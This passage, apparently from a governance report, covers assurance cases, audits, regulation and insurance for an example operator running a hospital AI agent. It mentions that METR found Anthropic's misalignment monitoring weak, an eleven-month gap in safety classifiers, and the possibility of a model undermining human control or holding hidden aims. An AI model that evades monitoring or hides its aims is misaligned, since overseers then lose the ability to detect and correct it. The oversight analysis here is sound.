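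| One vendor's firmware | Servers of several brands | A list of components for each model; a separate management network |
| One family of cryptography | Secure boot, model signatures, the data ledger, network traffic | A second algorithm; checks that need no signature |

The AWS outage of October 2025 and the strikes in the Gulf showed how much can fail within one region, and the outage also blocked some logins worldwide. An attacker who controls the identity provider could do more harm than an outage by logging in as both people whose approval an export requires. Servers bought from two brands may also share firmware, since many makers use the same management-controller firmware from AMI.

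Cryptography is the widest shared cause in the table. RSA, a common signature method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The public record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month. Weis said 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips.

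Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. A standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N is

work ≈ e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. Faster chips alone would therefore not threaten the operator's 2,048-bit keys for a long time. But the formula applies only to the best published method, and a better one could threaten the keys sooner.

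Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in cryptography that much of the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, not in any one company's software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems earlier.

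The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is at risk. It also quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

For the operator, that warning makes network encryption the most urgent change, because a thief who records hospital traffic today might be able to decrypt it in a few years. Signatures are at risk only once someone can forge them, but some signature keys take longer to replace. The key that starts secure boot is built into the chip during manufacture. If the manufacturer has no way to update it, the operator may have to replace the servers.

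Meanwhile, the operator can sign each release with both an old and a post-quantum algorithm and require both signatures to be valid. An attacker would then have to forge both, or steal the signing device if it holds both keys. Staff can also compare the model's hashes with a list kept offline, which requires no signature. Locked cabinets, permission checks and limits on outbound traffic don't depend on RSA either.

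*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to change algorithms, rather than faith in any single one, as the measure of readiness. The operator can produce evidence of that ability with a timed drill in which staff replace the signature algorithm on one server and restart it.

### Three published methods

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases. In the first, developers define the claims and evidence and identify who will decide whether to accept the case. In the second, they test, correct and retest the system until those people accept the case. In the third, they monitor the system and reassess it when something changes. The framework sets no thresholds of its own, so it can incorporate existing safety and security tests. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial and acknowledge that practical use requires more detail.

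*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance process run by an outside assessor. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, collects documents and data, and grades each stage of the project twice, once for the process and once for the outcome. One of the four possible overall results is that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This is useful because a company can't improve its result by withholding documents.

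The researchers tried their method on two real systems: a tool for tagging business documents that was no longer in use, and a tool still in testing that helps a public agency allocate housing. They learned from the interviews, for example, that managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was feasible.

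However, the team did not collect the systems' data or performance results, so the pilots mainly tested the process half of the method. Six outside experts thought the method was usable, but one of them could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that funded the research.

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that occasional audits are too slow for agents that may exist for only a few seconds. They break a claim into objectives, risks and automatic tests. Each test returns success or failure, and software combines the results into a weighted score with a green, amber or red light. They demonstrate the method on an invented firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. They also rated their own framework and thirteen existing ones on a scale they had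 designed, and found only their own ready for continuous assurance.

The weighted score is the weakest part of the method. In a simple example, a daily check for declining model performance succeeds 90 percent of the time, below the required 95 percent. The method records a failure and requires a repair, yet the top claim still gets a green light because its threshold is 90 percent.

The Copilot case has a similar problem. One of its tests, for a control that blocks unapproved AI tools, counts for 10 percent of a branch that counts for 60 percent of the total. If that control never worked and everything else was perfect, the total would be

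0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

With the thresholds from the simple example, that is also green. An average doesn't work for either kind of layering. When every part has to work, one failed part makes the claim false. When several safeguards protect against the same attack, the operator needs to know how often they fail together.

| Method | Result | How far tested | Use for the example operator |
|---|---|---|---|
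| Kapusta and colleagues | An argument and a plan for keeping it current | No reported trial | The structure of the case |
| Kim and colleagues | An outsider's graded report | Two pilots on existing systems, six expert interviews | A review before the first release |
| Lupo and colleagues | A continuously updated score | A worked example with an invented firm | Daily tests, with a rule that every essential one must pass |

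### Accepting a conclusion but not its evidence

A reviewer may accept a claim and still find the argument for it inadequate. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

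The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's other reviews also separate the two judgements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

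METR had much more access for the November work. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

How long a conclusion holds depends on why it was accepted. If the risk is low because the models are limited, a more capable model may invalidate the conclusion even if nothing else changes. The example operator's reviewers should therefore judge separately whether each claim is probably true and whether the evidence shows it. A hospital's auditor might think a leak is unlikely this year because few criminals have heard of the agent, but still find the injection tests inadequate. The auditor could then accept the claim for three months,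 or until the operator doubles its number of hospitals, and require better tests by then.

### The objection that assurance cases reward persuasive writing

The people who write an assurance case choose its claims, evidence and wording, and they usually want to release the product, so they may overlook its dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe. Kim and colleagues also worry that companies will use assurance for show.

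AI makes the problem worse. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

How well the case is written matters less if the operator specifies in advance which result would refute each claim. For example, if the agent stops in the thirtieth hour of the generator test, the claim about a two-day outage is false, however well the operator explains it. The operator can also pay a reviewer to look for errors, let the reviewer choose which tests to repeat, and give the hospitals the unedited findings.

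These measures work well for claims about generators and permissions, but less well for a claim that a model has no hidden aims, because there is no agreed test that would refute it. The operator should label such a claim as a judgement and make sure nothing essential depends on it. For example, the record store should reject an improper request whatever the model's aims.

### When to reopen the case

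Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The lists of guarantees and assumptions help the operator decide which changes are major. If a change affects a guarantee, the operator reassesses every claim that relies on that guarantee, including claims in other layers.

| Change | Claims to reopen | What to repeat |
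|---|---|---|
| The landlord updates the battery firmware | The site stays connected during voltage dips; the servers keep running | Settings export, dip test, server restart |
| The operator adds servers for the hospitals | The generators last 48 hours; the cooling is sufficient | Both tests at the new load |
| A supplier reports a poisoned batch | The model behaved safely in tests | A search of the ledger; tests with the supplier's examples |
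| The agent gains a voice feature | Stealing the weights would take years | The outbound-limit calculation |
| A hospital changes its login system | Only entitled people obtain records | Permission tests with current and former staff |
| Researchers weaken a signature algorithm | Every claim that relies on a signature | The algorithm-replacement drill; a check against the offline hashes |

The voice feature is the easiest change to miss, because the application team adds it while the model development team relies on the old limit. A change that affects no guarantee, such as a new button colour, only needs to be logged.

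Discovering a past failure can also reopen an assurance case. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. If the example operator discovers in June that an alarm has been disconnected since January, it has to reconnect the alarm, search five months of logs for what the alarm would have caught, and tell the hospitals that its assurance for those months had no basis.

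## Who checks the framework and what the law requires

The example operator wrote its own assurance case, so a hospital has to decide how far to trust it. That depends largely on who checked the evidence, what they could see and who paid them.

### Five kinds of check

| Check | What the checker can see | Who pays | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Everything | The operator | The operator believes it meets the requirement |
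| Customer audit | Whatever the contract opens to the customer | Usually the customer, plus the operator's staff time | The controls this customer asked about worked when it looked |
| Certification | Documents, interviews and samples within an agreed scope | The operator | An outsider found that the operator met a published standard within that scope |
| Regulator's inspection | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The inspector found no violation of that law |
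| Examiners inside the company | Daily work, including decisions before a release | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The examiners found no reason to object so far |

Self-assessment can have legal force. Under the EU AI Act, companies may assess most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III themselves. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency could therefore be used in European hospitals under a valid declaration that no outsider had reviewed. An agent that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment would go to a notified body, a government-approved testing organisation.

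A certifier is independent of the operator's staff but depends on the operator's fees, and a certifier known for failing clients may lose them to a competitor. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, reduce this problem. The period a check covers also matters. Many US customers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers a single date and a Type 2 report covers a period of months. If an alarm is disconnected for 30 days of the year, an auditor who visits on one random day has an 8 percent chance of arriving while it is disconnected, and four evenly spaced visits raise the chance only to 33 percent. An auditor who reads the whole year's logs can find the fault afterwards, so the hospital should ask for a Type 2 report.

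Examiners inside the company see the most, but they may come to think like its staff or lack the will to act. The Federal Reserve had a dedicated team supervising Silicon Valley Bank, and the Fed's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

The hospital should also ask who controlled the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but didn't. Readers of a less critical report couldn't tell what a company had removed.

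### Auditors hired before there is much to audit against

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. In December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

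The pledges are voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That order may be hard to avoid, because the profession barely exists yet. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the third-party audits in one proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. It expected developing them to take several years.

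### Binding duties, layer by layer

Most of the new American law concerns the model layer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The details below on New York and California come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

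| Layer | Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | NERC and PJM rules | Large computing sites and grid companies | Share data; later, stay connected during dips | Awaiting FERC |
| Hardware and data centre | NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large data-centre and cloud providers | Manage risks, including suppliers and backups; report incidents | National laws were due in October 2024 |
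| Data | HIPAA (US) | Hospitals and suppliers that handle their patients' records | Protect the records; report breaches | In force |
| Data | AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data governance | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Model | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
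| Model | SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| Model | RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Model | SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | Law starts in 2027, audits in 2028 |
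| Application | AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resist attacks such as data poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A model can be above the legal threshold in one jurisdiction and below it in another. The example operator used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations for training, which is nearly twice the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk but only about a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which California's law begins. California's AI law therefore does not cover this operator, even when it supplies a Californian hospital.

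NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to put it into national law, and many missed the deadline. A provider that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Its managers must approve the security measures and may be personally liable for failures. The directive's definition of cloud services includes software sold over the internet, so the operator may be covered if it offers the agent in Europe, and would then have to appoint a representative there. Running AI in a Virginia building doesn't by itself bring the building under the directive. European hospitals are also subject to NIS2 and must manage the risks from their suppliers, so they will probably write similar deadlines into their contracts even if the operator is exempt.

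No federal statute in the United States covers the whole stack. The closest thing is an executive order of 2 June 2026, number 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). (The "new" order that Orton (2026), in *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*, discussed in late August is probably this one.) It gives instructions to federal agencies and places no duties on AI companies:

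- The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Companies take part voluntarily.
- CISA helps operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools.
- The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
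- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order states that its section on new models authorises no mandatory licensing or permits. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the voluntary access scheme was final. The example operator has little to do under this order, but its customers might benefit from the tools. The operator should ask the clearinghouse whether it can receive warnings.

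### Bills before Congress

Three bills would turn parts of this voluntary system into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
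| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

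Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but say its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

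Two earlier proposals differ on who could shut down a model and what would happen to state law. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. An emergency shutdown could harm patients if hospitals depended on the model, so anyone drafting such a power should ask how quickly customers can switch to working by hand.

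### A common hazard scale with resident examiners

An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, objects to letting each company decide for itself how dangerous its models are. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a single scale of danger within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check whether the safeguards match the level. They would have no say over content moderation or business decisions. AI for high-risk military missions would also have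 to pass independent tests before use, and contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

This scale would grade a model by the harm it could do, whereas RAND's security levels grade protection. The two could be used together, with each hazard level setting the RAND level a model needs, as Google DeepMind's framework already does. But the hazards on the list are catastrophes, so a two-day outage of the example operator's agent, or the theft of patient records from 40 hospitals, would probably not place the agent on the scale.

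Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes a similar arrangement. Its August blueprint starts with government examiners and would let accredited private verifiers help only once their market is robust enough to keep them from serving the companies that pay them. In ARI's example, a regulator approves and publishes the safety framework of an invented company, Unicorn, so the company can no longer quietly change its promises. A few weeks later, the regulator begins placing examiners there. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers from the start. ARI's caution seems justified while there are so few qualified auditors, although government would have to hire from the same small pool.

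### One overseer or several

The bills and the hazard scale mostly deal with models. People also disagree about who should oversee the whole system, from power substations to AI agents.

The US government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and health care. Each has a lead agency that coordinates with industry. ARI argues in *The Invisible Backbone* that the president should make AI another sector, and applies four criteria from CISA: the sector is coherent, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules leave a gap, and coordination would help. Its proposed sector includes models, data centres, chipmaking and the systems that deliver AI to customers. The American Security Project wants a 17th sector for AI data centres alone. That version would clearly cover the example operator's landlord, but it would not give anyone a new duty to protect the training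 recipe in a researcher's notebook.

Those who prefer existing regulators would have energy regulators oversee the power supply, telecoms regulators oversee networks and health regulators oversee medical products. The agencies would share a mapping of which evidence satisfies which rule.

**Expertise.** Few people can evaluate an advanced model, and a single authority could bring them together instead of letting a dozen agencies compete for them. But much of the stack isn't AI. Grid engineers worked out why data centres disconnected from the Virginia grid, and an AI authority would have had to hire its own engineers or ask them. Expertise therefore favours a central authority for models and the existing regulators for energy.

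According to the American Security Project, AI data centres now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and the overlapping rules slow construction. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, also calls a regulatory patchwork costly and confusing, but proposes a single federal law that overrides state laws. A new federal agency wouldn't override them, and ARI opposes doing so. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Defenders of existing regulators can reply that an AI agent used in a hospital already answers to health and privacy authorities, so a new regulator would add paperwork unless it replaced an existing one.

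The first Virginia event was in July 2024, but NERC does not expect to propose a minimum for ride-through until 2027, which is slow for a specialist regulator facing a known problem. A new authority needs a law, a budget and staff, and the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act suggests that it would also be slow. Designating a sector is faster because the president can do it without Congress. But designation alone would probably bring more coordination than enforcement, since ARI separately asks Congress to give the executive power to set security baselines.

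**Gaps** in oversight are the strongest argument for a single overseer. ARI says that fibre and power lines often share the same corridors, so one storm or excavator can cut both, and a data centre on backup power is useless if its fibre is cut. The American Security Project finds that no federal body covers the point where water systems and information technology meet, and that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. A shared mapping can't close such gaps because it can only list existing rules. But a new AI sector would also have boundaries. ARI would include power plants built for a data centre and leave the wider grid in the energy sector, so the boundary would move from the building's fence to somewhere near the substation.

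Combining the two positions fits this evidence better than adopting either in full. The specialist regulators would keep their own tests, and a lead agency would collect incident reports from all layers and run joint exercises where two regulators' responsibilities meet. The American Security Project proposes a similar coordinating body alongside its new sector. The lead agency should have the power to require tests, because without it the agency could not have made anyone restart a server on generator power.

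### What checking costs a small firm

An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $200,000 audit costs 2 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 million in revenue, and 0.04 percent for a firm with $500 million. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small firms. New York uses a revenue threshold, and NIS2 exempts most small providers, but customers still ask exempt firms about security.

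Suppose each of the operator's 40 hospitals sends its own questionnaire with one question for each of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, and each answer takes ten minutes:

40 × 247 × 10 minutes ≈ 1,647 hours

That is about a year's work for one person. A single set of answers that all 40 accept would take 41 hours. This saving is the best practical argument for certificates and shared mappings. The hospitals gain too, because they can spend the time they save checking whether the answers are true.

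### Insurance as a private route

Insurers can require checks that the law does not, because they can charge more or refuse to cover a company that fails them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurers do not yet do this for AI agents. Much of the risk is "silent", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. A company may think it is covered and learn after a loss that it is not. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, which make the policies clearer but leave the company to pay for the excluded losses.

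Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers set prices using audits, red-teaming and performance tests, because they argue that agents change too quickly for insurers to rely on years of claims, as they would in an ordinary market. Suppose the operator has a 2 percent chance each year of a leak that costs $10 million, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year. Better controls that halve the chance would cut that loss by $100,000, and an insurer that trusts the evidence could pass on some of the saving as a lower premium. As a precedent, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity.

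Losses that arrive together are the hardest to insure. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures of an upstream model provider for now. The example operator is the hospitals' upstream provider. A hospital could therefore buy AI insurance that doesn't cover the event it fears most, so it should check for this exclusion before relying on the policy.

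The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and the forecast that insurance cover worth billions could exist by 2030 depends on insurers cooperating. Insurance also pays after the harm, so it can compensate a patient whose records leaked but can't make those records private again.

### The example operator's calendar

Suppose the operator sells to American hospitals now and also offers the agent in the EU. These are the requests it should expect:

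| When | Who may ask | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Before each contract, then every year | Hospitals | The assurance case, unedited findings, tests of the current release |
| At each renewal | Insurer | Past incidents, test results, the agent's permissions |
| At any time | US health department | Its risk analysis and safeguards for patient records |
| Within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Notice that the model has crossed the threshold |
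| On request | EU AI Office | Model documentation, including energy use |
| During 2027, if FERC approves the standards | Utility | Data on the site's load and equipment |
| From 2 December 2027 | National authorities in the EU | The self-assessment and logs, if the agent ranks emergency patients |
| From 16 January 2028, if FERC accepts PJM's date | PJM, through the utility | Proof that the site meets the ride-through rules |
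| From 2 August 2028 | Notified body | The technical file, if the agent is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

After an incident, the deadlines are much shorter. If NIS2 applies and the operator discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that records have leaked, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. HIPAA allows up to 60 days to notify an American hospital, but a contract may allow only one day. The operator should prepare one notice that meets the strictest deadline, with blanks for facts that take longer to establish, and keep a list of who receives it.

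California's law is missing from the table because the model was trained with too little computing to be covered. If the next model used six times as much, it would exceed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the operator would also have to check its revenue against the thresholds for large developers. The person who approves the training budget should therefore tell the lawyers about the planned run before it starts.
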